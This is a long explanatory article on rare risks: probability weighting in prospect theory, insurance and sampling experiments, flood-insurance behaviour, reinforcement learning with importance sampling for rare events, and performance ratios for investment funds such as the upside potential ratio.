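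Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers a choice between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, and 68% took the certain sum. Both options paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points. In a second choice, both paid nothing in that event, and 77% took the bet. More than half of the managers took the certain sum in the first choice and the bet in the second, which violates the independence axiom.

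### How strong the evidence is at 1%

The 1992 estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions at a computer. The screen showed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list of seven amounts narrowed the range within which the student switched between the gamble and the sure amount. The midpoint of that range was used as the gamble's cash equivalent. The students received $25 for taking part, whatever they chose.

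Their choices formed what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern:

| | Probability of 10% or less | Probability of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 78% risk-seeking | 88% risk-averse |
| Losses | 80% risk-averse | 87% risk-seeking |

Lotteries belong in the top left cell and insurance in the bottom left. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies, although individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between their two answers averaged only 0.55.

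The data on very small risks are limited. The median student would give up $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, and $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400. Scaled up to a loss of 1,000, these premiums are 15 and 35, well below and well above the 25.5 that the formula gives. Tversky and Kahneman recommend the formula for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the weight of 0.040 for a 1% risk is an extrapolation. They warn that people may either greatly overweight probabilities nearer to zero or neglect them altogether.

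The 1979 experiments also tested smaller probabilities. When the choice was between losing 5 for certain and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, 83% took the certain loss, though the expected losses are equal. When the same sums were gains, 72% took the gamble. In 2019, 4,098 people in 19 countries answered 17 of the 20 original questions, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. Of the 13 comparisons between questions that support the theory, 12 came out as they had in 1979, mostly with smaller effects. The comparison between the two 0.1% questions was one of the less reliable ones. It held in the combined data, but in only 12 of the 19 countries individually. The sums in all these questions were hypothetical.

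### Some pay too much and others pay nothing

Experiments with real losses show a pattern that is not visible in the median. *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency on hazardous waste sites, describes a game with a bag of red and white poker chips. Subjects saw the chips beforehand and knew how many of each color were in the bag. Before each draw they could bid for insurance, and anyone without it lost a fixed sum if the chip was red.

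One chip in a hundred was red, and drawing it meant losing $40, so the expected loss was $0.40 a draw. The most common bid for insurance was $1.00, and the second most common was zero. The 1992 estimates give a maximum premium of $1.02 for this risk, which is close to the $1.00 bids but doesn't account for the bids of zero. In a version with a $4 loss and probabilities from 1% to 90%, average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where they split in the same way. The split persisted through 50 rounds of the $40 game, despite the experience participants gained.

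McClelland and colleagues regard the bids of about $1 as errors. Over a hundred draws, steady buyers spent about $100 to avoid an expected loss of $40, and many went broke. Someone who never insured would have lost more than $100 only by drawing at least three red chips, which has a probability of about 8%. Bids also drifted down during long runs of white chips and rose after a red one. A settled preference for safety would not explain these changes, because the contents of the bag stayed the same.

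None of the subjects said afterward that they had multiplied the loss by its probability. McClelland and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether a risk is worth thinking about. Those who dismiss it bid zero. The others start from how bad the loss would be, then lower their concern because it may not happen, but not by enough. Unlike a single smooth weighting curve, which can describe only one of these groups, this two-step account explains both.

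Other researchers had also found that people ignore small risks. In the laboratory studies of *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against rare large ones. One explanation in the paper is that people don't protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, derive such a threshold from expected utility by assuming that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, which may not seem worthwhile. This is plausible for a homeowner who has never looked at a flood map, but it can't explain a bid of zero from someone who has just seen the chips counted and so already knows the probability.

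Worry may explain what people pay for insurance better than the probability of a loss does. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing, even when they knew the exact probability, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, making it a thousand times larger hardly changed what people would pay, and worry mattered much more. An earlier experiment, reported in *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), likewise found that people's concern, rather than their judgment of the probability, separated those who ignored the risk from those who overpaid.

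### Preferences, mistakes or noise

Researchers also dispute why some people overweight small risks. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the pattern appears even without risk. His subjects valued lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is a certain payment of 10% of $25, or $2.50, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at anything else. Yet the subjects' valuations of the mirrors showed apparent probability weighting, often as strong as in their valuations of the lotteries, and people with the largest distortions in one task tended to have the largest in the other. Oprea concludes that much of what economists attribute to risk preferences comes from mistakes in valuing something complicated.

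In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Oprea's data and attributed the match between lotteries and their riskless mirrors to a confusing design. Three quarters of the subjects had made errors on the comprehension questions, and the match came from these subjects. They also chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as subjects in earlier studies. If people didn't understand that the mirrors were riskless, their answers can't show how they value riskless payments.

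The reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that the two tasks are equivalent. It doesn't prove that probability weights reflect preferences, since a person can understand a lottery and still misjudge what it is worth. Even if Oprea's result holds, it wouldn't show that people weight risks correctly. Someone who overvalues 10% of $25 may also overvalue a 10% chance of $25, and would still buy too much insurance.

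Other economists attribute the weights to cognitive noise. On this view, people form an imprecise impression of a probability and then adjust it toward a default near the middle of the range. Someone who puts 94% of the weight on the stated figure and 6% on a default of one half would treat 1% as about 4% and 99% as about 96%. These are close to the 1992 weights for losses. Carelessness can have a similar effect near zero, because an estimate there can be much too high but only slightly too low. The noise account predicts that clearer presentation would bring the weights closer to the stated probabilities. Like the weighting curve, it does not explain why some people bid nothing.

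Tversky and Kahneman reject one version of the error explanation, that people don't think hard when little is at stake. They cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value. This is good evidence against laziness, but people may still not know how to value the gamble, and money alone wouldn't teach them. McClelland and colleagues' unsuccessful buyers had real money at stake, and they left knowing that they had done something wrong but not what.

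### Whether a planner should use these weights

The best route for the mail robot of the first section depends on whether its owner's probability weights are preferences or errors. With the 1992 estimates, a 0.1% chance of a fall gets a weight of about 0.0084, more than eight times its probability. The short route then has a harm of 11.2 and the long route 8.9 (leaving out the common factor of 2.25), so these weights favor the long route, which avoids the stairs. If the weights are preferences, sending the robot past the stairs goes against what the owner wants, but if they are errors, the long route wastes a minute per trip on average.

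Some planners do take the weights as their objective, among them the method that Cubuktepe and Topcu (2018) present in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures*. But Tversky and Kahneman call their theory descriptive and not normative, meaning that it is about how people choose and not how they should. Following the weights can also make a plan unstable. Suppose a game ends at once with a probability of 75%, and anyone who survives that stage can take 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. Seen from the start, these are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and the weights favor the larger prize. A player who reaches the second stage finds that the weights now favor the certain 3,000, although nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. This breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, on which dynamic programming depends. (When Kahneman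 and Tversky made people choose before the first stage, 78% picked the certain 3,000, apparently because they ignored the stage that both options shared.)

People who buy insurance because they are worried get relief as well as a payout if the loss occurs. An expected-utility planner can count that relief as part of the outcome, which may make paying 15 sensible. But if people worry just as much when a risk becomes a thousand times larger, their worry is a poor guide to how much protection to buy.

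Treating the weights as errors means planning with the stated probabilities and expressing any aversion to the loss through utility. A high premium can still be reasonable. A person with logarithmic utility and wealth of 50,000 who faces a 1% chance of losing 49,000 should pay up to about 1,900 for insurance, nearly four times the expected loss, without overweighting anything. McClelland and colleagues suggest encouraging people to dismiss very small risks. This is good advice for a $40 loss in a game, but following it could ruin the owner of an uninsured house.

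*A Black Swan Hypothesis* also treats human weights as misperceptions, but its formal model conflicts with its insurance example. The model uses a curve that underweights rare losses, the reverse of the 1992 estimates, so a 1% risk would have a weight below 0.01. A loss of 1,000 can feel at most about 67 times as bad as paying the premium of 15. After weighting, the risk feels less than 0.67 times as bad as paying the premium, so the person would refuse the insurance. The paper is about preventing rare disasters that people perceive as impossible, so its argument fits the people who bid zero better than those who pay 15.

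Stating a risk over a longer period may help people who would otherwise dismiss it. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) attribute people's tendency to prepare too little for rare catastrophes to biases in risk perception, and study the effect of stating the chance of a loss over many years instead of one. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, which is harder to dismiss. People also weight losses fairly accurately around that probability, since the 1992 formula gives 26% a weight of 0.30. The longer period could therefore persuade some people to buy insurance without making others overpay as much as they do for a stated risk of 1%.

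## Learning a rare risk from experience: why samples hide disasters

The people in the previous section knew the odds because an experimenter had stated them or shown them the chips. Many everyday risks come without a stated probability, so people have to judge them from past events. Someone deciding whether to back up a computer may know only how often their own hard drives have failed. People who learn odds this way tend to choose as if they gave rare events too little weight, whereas they tend to overweight small probabilities they are told.

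*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) suggests that this may explain some disagreements between doctors and parents. Both can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But the doctor has probably also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure.

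### Two unmarked buttons

In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had people choose repeatedly between two buttons on a screen. One always paid 3, and the other paid 4 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing. Participants had to learn this from the payoffs. They chose the risky button 63% of the time. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, which stated the odds, 20% of people chose the risky option.

Barron and Erev also tested losses. One button always lost 3, and the other had a 10% chance of losing 32. The risky button was slightly worse on average, but people pressed it in 60% of 400 rounds (Barron and Yechiam, 2009, *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*).

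Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, these participants learned the odds from experience and chose many times instead of once. To separate these two differences, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, choices for real money. Half the students read the odds. The other half could press each button as often as they liked, at no cost, to see what it paid, and then made a single choice that counted. The table gives the percentage who chose the first option in each pair.

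| Choice | Odds stated | Odds learned by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 20% chance of 4, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or losing 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

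The choice in the last row is the most like a disaster. Most students who read about the large loss paid to avoid it, but most who sampled the buttons did not. The average difference across the six choices was 36 percentage points. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, but all six differences are in the direction we would expect if students who sampled underweighted rare events. Since these students made only one choice that counted, the effect does not depend on making repeated choices.

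### What fifteen draws leave out

The typical student in the sampling group stopped after 15 draws. Even if all 15 came from the risky button, a disaster with a 1% probability would have about an 86% chance (0.99^15) of never appearing. But the students divided their draws between the two buttons, so they drew only about seven times from each, which raises that chance to about 93%. A person would need 299 draws from the risky button to have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once.

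When many people each draw 15 times from an option with a 1% chance of disaster, their samples are accurate on average, with disasters making up about 1% of all draws. But about 86% of people see no disaster, while the other 14% see one in at least 1 of their 15 draws, which makes it look nearly seven times as common as it is, or more. Most people therefore choose as if the risk did not exist, and the rest are probably too cautious.

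In the experiment, students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied in 78% of cases. When the rare event was the loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen it less often than expected chose the risky button, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 data sets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling. People who could decide when to stop sampling took a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they did not see every possible outcome.

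The average gap between stated and sampled odds was much smaller than 36 points. Wulff and colleagues found a gap of 9.7 points when they counted choices consistent with underweighting the rarest event, and 13.4 points when they counted choices that contradict the usual predictions of cumulative prospect theory. The gap was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other safe, as in a choice between a small certain loss and the risk of a rare disaster, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, it was about 7.5 points, perhaps because both contained rare events whose effects partly canceled out.

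Sampling takes only time in these experiments, yet people stop early, perhaps partly because small samples make choices look easy. The average payoffs people saw differed by about 40% between the two options, while the expected values in the stated problems differed by only 19%. A person who has seen seven good results from the risky button has no obvious reason to keep looking.

### Recency, and what remains when the sample is fair

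If someone has never seen the large loss, ignoring it doesn't show that they give it too little weight. The psychologists Craig Fox and Liat Hadar made this objection in 2006, arguing that the gap may come from sampling error rather than from how people weigh rare events. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) recounts their objection but disputes that sampling error is the whole explanation.

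Another possible explanation is recency, the tendency for later draws to influence a choice more than earlier ones. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so recency would reduce its influence even in a long sample. Hertwig and colleagues found that the average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

Later experiments gave mixed results on recency, and Wulff and colleagues found a likely reason. Recency appeared when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, and disappeared when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop when a few striking results convince them which option to choose, which would make the last draws good predictors of the choice. Fading memory is a weaker explanation, since the fixed samples were usually longer and should have been harder to remember.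 According to Wulff and colleagues, stopping after striking results can't by itself cause people to underweight rare events.

To remove sampling error, they looked at the 3,681 cases, about 9% of the total, in which the outcomes people had seen roughly matched the true probabilities. A gap remained, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately.

Barron and Yechiam controlled the sample more tightly. In their experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options had an average loss of 3. After every choice, the screen showed the outcomes of both options, and everyone saw the same sequence, which included exactly 15 large losses. The students still chose the risky option 74% of the time, and 80% of the time in the second half.

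In the second half of the experiment, Barron and Yechiam asked students before each round how likely the large loss was. The average answer was 27%, though the loss had occurred in only about 16% of rounds so far. Of the 24 students, 15 overestimated the chance of the loss but still favored the button that caused it. Just after a large loss, students pressed the risky button less often, even though they thought another loss was less likely than usual. Barron and Yechiam found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where people behaved more cautiously immediately after a suicide bombing but believed that the risk had fallen. People's estimates of a risk may therefore be a poor guide to how they will act on it.

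These choices don't prove that the students underweighted the loss. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function for losses, a weight of 0.15 gives the gamble a harm of 2.1 and the certain loss a harm of 2.6, so students who weighted the loss accurately would also choose the gamble. The results do rule out the weight of about 0.22 that Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives a stated 15% chance of loss. A second experiment is better evidence of underweighting, because some of its 40 participants chose between gains, where the curve of the value function slightly favors the certain sum. The gain and loss groups together chose the risky button about 80% of the time.

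Direct measurements of the weights conflict. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses that found underweighting of rare events in choices from experience and 14 that found overweighting. These analyses compare people's weights with the frequencies they saw, which may be lower than the true risk. A sample also leaves people less certain of the risk than a stated probability does, even when the figures match, because two losses in 20 draws could come from a 5% risk or a 20% one. Klingebiel and Zhu found that people who choose from samples respond to this uncertainty, so part of the remaining gap may reflect what people know rather than how they weight it.

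People might not be using probabilities at all. When they had missed a possible outcome, 89% of their choices went to the option with the higher average in their own draws, compared with 66% when they had seen every outcome. Picking the option with the best average so far is a simple rule that usually works, but someone who follows it will ignore any disaster that hasn't appeared in their draws.

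### Flood insurance after a flood

Homeowners in the United States have better information about floods than the students had about the buttons. Most communities have decades of flood records, and official maps show where each property lies relative to the flood plain. If homeowners used all this information, one more flood would barely change their estimate of the risk.

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance purchases before and after large regional floods across the country. In flooded communities, the number of policies per person rose by up to 9%, then declined steadily until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. The same rise and fall occurred when a community flooded again. Prices don't explain this pattern, since the federal government sets the premiums and barely changes them after a flood.

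Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years. A sixth flood the next year raises the observed rate from 10% to 11.8%, which gives residents little reason to reconsider insurance. But a resident who has lived there for only five years, all dry, and ignores earlier records would see the rate rise from zero to 16.7%. After nine more dry years, it would fall to 6.7%. Gallagher found that a model in which homeowners use the full record could not reproduce the pattern in the insurance data, while models that give recent floods more weight could.

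The effect may fade because people forget the flood, or because those who remember it move away and newcomers replace them. Gallagher could not follow individual homeowners, but the effect faded faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers are part of the explanation. Insurance purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. The increase was the same whether or not the two communities had similar flood histories, so viewers apparently didn't consider how relevant the flood was to them.

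More recent evidence suggests that the effect can last when people learn something new from a flood. *Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025) compares properties inside the official 100-year flood zone with those just outside it, using data from New York after Hurricane Sandy, according to the working-paper version, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024). The rise in insurance vanished after three years inside the zone but was highly persistent just outside, where the risk was still substantial. Homeowners inside the zone already had an official warning before the storm, which may be why they learned less from the flood.

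Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, cite estimates that more than two thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance. Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring flood underinsurance in the USA*, calculate that 70% of annual flood losses to single-family homes, or $17.1 billion, would be uninsured. Going without insurance is not always a mistake. In the period Gallagher studied, most homeowners paid 30% to 40% more than their expected damage, so a person who valued the risk at its average would have declined to buy. But that reasoning does not explain why purchases surge after each flood.

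Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) note in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that people who judge a risk by the examples they can recall may underestimate the risk of human extinction, since nobody can recall an example of it.

### Learning algorithms that never meet the disaster

The planners in the earlier sections started with a model that contained the probabilities. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, often has no such model and estimates the value of its actions from the rewards it receives. It can miss a rare disaster for the same reason as the students.

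Suppose an action usually earns 1 point but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 20,000. Its true average is about −1, so a safe action worth 0 is better. If a learning program tries the risky action in 10,000 training episodes, there is a 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, chance that the loss never occurs. The program then values the action at +1 and adopts it. If the loss occurs exactly once, which is also about 37% likely, the estimate is close to the true average. If it occurs more than once, the estimate is −3 or lower. The estimates are correct on average over many training runs, but more than a third of the runs end with the wrong choice.

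With 100,000 episodes, the chance of missing the loss would fall to about 1 in 22,000. The program would also encounter about ten disasters, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

Many learning programs have a form of recency built in. A common method, temporal-difference learning, updates the value V of a state s after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ (gamma) is the discount factor, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far each new result moves the estimate. If α stays at 0.01 and each episode is a single step, one loss of 20,000 lowers the estimate in the example from 1 to about −199. Each ordinary result then raises it, and after about 530 of them it is positive again. A program that kept trying the action would rate it above the safe one about 95% of the time, much as homeowners drop their insurance in the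 years after a flood. Reducing α over time avoids this, but it doesn't help a program that has never experienced the loss.

### Making disasters common in the simulator

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, proposed a remedy for programs that train in a simulator. The simulator produces the rare event far more often than it happens in reality, and the program corrects for this by giving each such event less weight, a technique statisticians call importance sampling.

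If the true probability is ε and the simulated one is q, the program multiplies results that follow a rare event by ε/q, and all other results by (1 − ε)/(1 − q). Suppose the simulator raises the chance of the 20,000-point loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Each loss then has a weight of 0.001 and each ordinary result a weight of about 1.11. The average is

0.1 × 0.001 × (−20,000) + 0.9 × 1.11 × 1 ≈ −2 + 1 = −1,

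which is the true value. In 10,000 episodes the program now meets about 1,000 losses instead of one, and the typical error of its estimate falls from about 2 points to about 0.06.

The algorithm also learns how often to simulate the event. The target frequency is the event's share of the state's value, counting both gains and losses as positive amounts. In the example, the loss contributes −2 and the ordinary result contributes +1, so the simulator would produce the loss in two thirds of episodes. A rare event with trivial consequences would seldom be simulated.

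Frank and colleagues tested this on a simulated telecommunications network that linked ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every four years. The network had no spare links, so any failure cut off some cities and led to large penalties. The algorithm made each link fail about once every 54 days instead. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while ordinary temporal-difference learning gave widely varying estimates and took much longer to reach the same value. Faster learning saved a lot of computing because every episode simulated ten years of traffic.

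The method requires someone to know which events are dangerous and what their true probability is. If an engineer enters a failure rate that is ten times too low, the program will give failures a tenth of their proper weight, however many it has seen. The events must also happen independently of the program's current action. A link failure meets this condition, but a crash that a driver causes by speeding does not. The 2008 algorithm only estimates how good a given policy is, so finding a better one requires other methods.

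Later methods relax some of these requirements. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling*, treat the environment as an agent that learns which events to produce. According to *Scalable Safety-critical Policy Evaluation With Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, the same method finds rare events and estimates their probability at the same time, so nobody has to list the events beforehand. Importance sampling estimates how often failures happen, unlike the stress tests of ACAS X, which looked for likely examples of failure.

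Disasters that need a long chain of events are harder to sample, because the correction weights multiply at every step and a few simulated histories can dominate the estimate. Corso and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, developed two algorithms for estimating the probability of failure over such sequences. More recently, researchers have tried to estimate the chance of rare outputs from language models, because a harmful one may never appear in any test of practical size.

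## Rating investment funds: the upside potential ratio

Investors usually judge a fund by its past returns, so they can miss a rare disaster for the same reason as the students with the unmarked buttons. Performance ratios condense those returns into one number. The best known, the Sharpe ratio, divides a fund's average return above a safe interest rate by the standard deviation of its returns. In 1999, Frank Sortino, Robert van der Meer and Auke Plantinga proposed the upside potential ratio, which compares gains above a target with shortfalls below it. Large losses count for much more in this ratio than in a plain average, but a fund with a known chance of ruin can still have the best score.

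### Why Sortino gave up the ratio named after him

Standard deviation treats a surprisingly good year as risk. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the next year. The analyst buys that half and bets against the other. Between 1981 and 1999, this strategy would have earned an average of about 64% a year in a typical industry and never lost money. Yet its Sharpe ratio for all industries together would have been only 4.26, because the gains varied from year to year. Ordinary stock-picking strategies often score between 1 and 3 when tested on past data.

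Sortino, who died in May 2026, wanted to separate good volatility from bad. Advisor Perspectives' *Remembering Dr. Frank Sortino* (2026) summarizes his complaint that standard deviation "penalizes home runs". His first alternative starts from a minimal acceptable return, the return an investor needs to reach a goal such as paying a pension. It measures returns against this target instead of the safe interest rate, and counts only shortfalls below the target as risk (CFA Institute, *The Sortino Ratio*). A colleague named it the Sortino ratio. *Beyond the Sortino Ratio*, by Sortino, van der Meer and colleagues, reports that Sortino wanted to call it the "mean-lower partial moment ranking ratio" and later discarded it for the upside potential ratio.

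Partial moments are averages that cover only one side of the target. If R is the return and m the minimal acceptable return, the lower and upper partial moments of order n are

LPMₙ = E[max(m − R, 0)ⁿ] and UPMₙ = E[max(R − m, 0)ⁿ].

LPM₁ is the average shortfall, with every month that meets the target counted as zero. LPM₂ squares each shortfall before averaging, and its square root is called the downside deviation. The ratios that use a target are then:

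- Sortino ratio = (average return − m) / √LPM₂
- Omega ratio = UPM₁ / LPM₁
- upside potential ratio = UPM₁ / √LPM₂

The average return minus the target equals UPM₁ − LPM₁, so a shortfall both lowers the Sortino ratio's numerator and raises its denominator. Plantinga, van der Meer and Sortino (2001) point out that the numerator of the upside potential ratio includes only returns above the target. Their behavioral rationale is that investors want as much as possible above the target and protection below it, so the ratio measures the two separately.

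Because the upside potential ratio treats returns above the target separately from those below it, it can rank a fund that loses money on average above one that makes money. Suppose the target is 0 and a fund gains 1% or loses 1.2% with equal probability. It loses money on average, so its Sortino ratio is negative, but its upside potential ratio is 0.59. Some funds that make money on average score lower, including the first of the two below.

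### Two funds and a rare loss

Suppose that the target and the safe interest rate are both 0. Each month, Fund A gains 1% with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 20%. Fund B gains 1% with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 1%. Their upside potential ratios are:

- Fund A: 0.99 × 1 / √(0.01 × 20²) = 0.99 / 2 ≈ 0.50
- Fund B: 0.8 × 1 / √(0.2 × 1²) = 0.8 / 0.447 ≈ 1.79

The last column of the table shows Fund A with its chance of a loss reduced to 1 in 10,000.

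| | Fund A | Fund B | Fund A with a rarer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return (%) | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.38 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| Sortino ratio | 0.40 | 1.34 | 4.99 |
| Omega ratio | 4.95 | 4.00 | 500 |
| Upside potential ratio | 0.50 | 1.79 | 5.00 |

Someone who goes by the average return would choose Fund A, while the upside potential ratio puts Fund B far ahead because it squares shortfalls. A 1% chance of losing 20 and a 20% chance of losing 1 have the same average shortfall, 0.2, so the Omega ratio gives them equal weight and, like the average return, ranks Fund A first. The average squared shortfall is twenty times as large for the first risk as for the second.

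If the loss is rare enough, Fund A ranks higher than Fund B on every measure in the table. On the upside potential ratio, Fund A moves ahead when the monthly chance of losing 20% falls below about 1 in 1,280. If Fund A could lose everything instead of 20%, it would still rank higher once the chance of that loss fell below about 1 in 32,000.

Borrowing can also turn the loss into ruin without changing the ratio. Suppose an investor borrows at the safe rate of 0 to hold five times as much of the original Fund A. The gain becomes 5% and the loss 100%. The numerator and the denominator both grow fivefold, so the ratio stays at 0.50. Goetzmann and colleagues note that borrowing doesn't change the Sharpe ratio either. Both ratios measure reward per unit of risk, so an investor can't determine from them how much risk to take.

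None of this conflicts with expected utility theory. If a fund has the highest upside potential ratio on offer, it also has the highest expected utility for a utility function of this form:

u(R) = R − m above the target, and u(R) = −k(m − R)² below it.

To see why, let c be the best ratio and D the downside deviation of the fund that achieves it. A fund with downside deviation d has an upside of at most cd. Since (d − D)² is never negative, d is at most (d² + D²)/(2D). With k = c/(2D), every fund's expected utility is therefore at most cD/2, and the best fund reaches this bound.

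When Fund B is best, k is 2. A loss of 1 then reduces utility by 2 and a loss of 20 reduces it by 800, so Fund B has an expected utility of 0.4 and Fund A about −7. When the rarer loss makes Fund A best, k is 12.5. The utility function depends on which funds the investor is comparing, much as the airline planner's θ changed from trip to trip.

### Whether the ratio corrects for probability weighting

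The upside potential ratio multiplies each gain and each squared shortfall by its ordinary probability, so it does not correct for probability weighting, although people sometimes credit it with doing so. Like cumulative prospect theory, it uses a reference point and treats gains differently from losses.

The square root in the downside deviation can't change which of two sets of losses counts as worse, because it applies to the total, after each squared loss has been multiplied by its probability. It may still make the ratio look as though it overweights rare losses. If a fund has only one possible loss, with probability p, its downside deviation is the size of the loss times √p. For a probability of 1%, √p is 0.1, which is more than the decision weight of 0.040 from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula.

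The ratio also fails to reproduce the certainty effect. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If each option also carries the same small chance of a loss, so that the ratio is defined, and the target is 0, the upsides of the 3,000 and 4,000 prizes are proportional to 3,000 and 3,200 in the first choice and to 750 and 800 in the second. The larger prize therefore has the higher ratio both times.

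Downside deviation also fails to match how most people choose between likely losses, where they take risks. A certain loss of 10 has a downside deviation of 10, and a 50% chance of losing 20 has one of about 14, so the measure ranks the gamble as worse. Under the 1992 value function, the gamble is less painful than the certain loss, even without probability weighting. Koekebakker and Zakamouline (2008), in *Analysis of Financial Decision Making with Loss Aversion*, conclude that downside deviation is not a proper risk measure for investors with such a value function. These investors like uncertainty about the size of a loss, but downside deviation penalizes it by squaring losses.

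Koekebakker and Zakamouline treat probability weighting as a separate step, in which the investor calculates the partial moments from transformed probabilities. This can matter a great deal. With the 1992 formulas, a 1 in 10,000 loss gets a weight of about 0.0017, or 17 times its probability. Fund A's ratio then drops from 5.0 to about 1.2. Fund B's drops from 1.8 to about 1.2 as well, so an investor who applied these weights would find the two funds almost equally good. (The formula is an extrapolation at such small probabilities, so the near tie only illustrates the size of the effect.)

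"Correcting for" a bias could instead mean protecting investors from it by using the true probabilities. The upside potential ratio does that, but so does a plain average.

*Performance Measurement with Loss Aversion* (Gemmill, Hwang and Salmon, 2005) bases a performance measure on prospect theory but leaves out the theory's decision weights, calling the weighting function "not known and controversial". The measure divides gains by losses, each raised to a chosen power, and becomes the Omega ratio when both powers are 1. Gemmill, Hwang and Salmon also used 42 British closed-end funds to test whether such measures capture what investors want. These funds have a fixed number of shares, which often trade for less than the fund's holdings are worth. If a measure captures what investors want, funds that score well on it should trade at smaller discounts. They found no simple relationship between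 the discounts and any of their measures, including the Sortino ratio. They did not test the upside potential ratio, but its behavioral rationale is similar, and the result does not support it.

### Insured portfolios and ordinary funds

The choice of ratio matters most when returns are lopsided, as they are for an investor who buys put options as insurance. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so it protects its owner if the price falls. Plantinga and colleagues simulated an investor who must not lose money over the year. The investor holds an index fund with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and buys put options on it.

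| Largest possible loss | Downside deviation | Upside potential ratio | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.57% | 1.67 | 0.282 |
| 12% | 5.48% | 2.28 | 0.269 |
| 2% | 1.32% | 6.22 | 0.195 |
| about 0 | 0.06% | 117.9 | 0.164 |
| none (a gain of at least 1%) | 0 | infinite | 0.138 |

More insurance lowers the Sharpe ratio and raises the upside potential ratio. The upside potential ratio gives this investor a more useful ranking, since the Sharpe ratio is highest for the portfolio that could lose 35%. But when the denominator is zero, as in the last row, the upside potential ratio can't distinguish between portfolios that always meet the target. Plantinga and colleagues advise ranking such portfolios by their upside alone. With a target of 0, a savings account that pays 0.1% also has an infinite ratio, so it outranks every fund that could lose money.

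Plantinga and colleagues then compared the two ratios on 810 mutual funds from Belgium, France and the Netherlands, using monthly returns from 1994 to 1999 and excluding funds that held mostly bonds. With the safe interest rate as the target, the two ratios ranked the funds similarly, with a correlation of 97.2%. They attribute this to the shape of the returns, since a statistical test could not reject a normal distribution for 90.5% of the funds. When returns are normal, deviations above and below the average are symmetric, so measuring them separately adds little.

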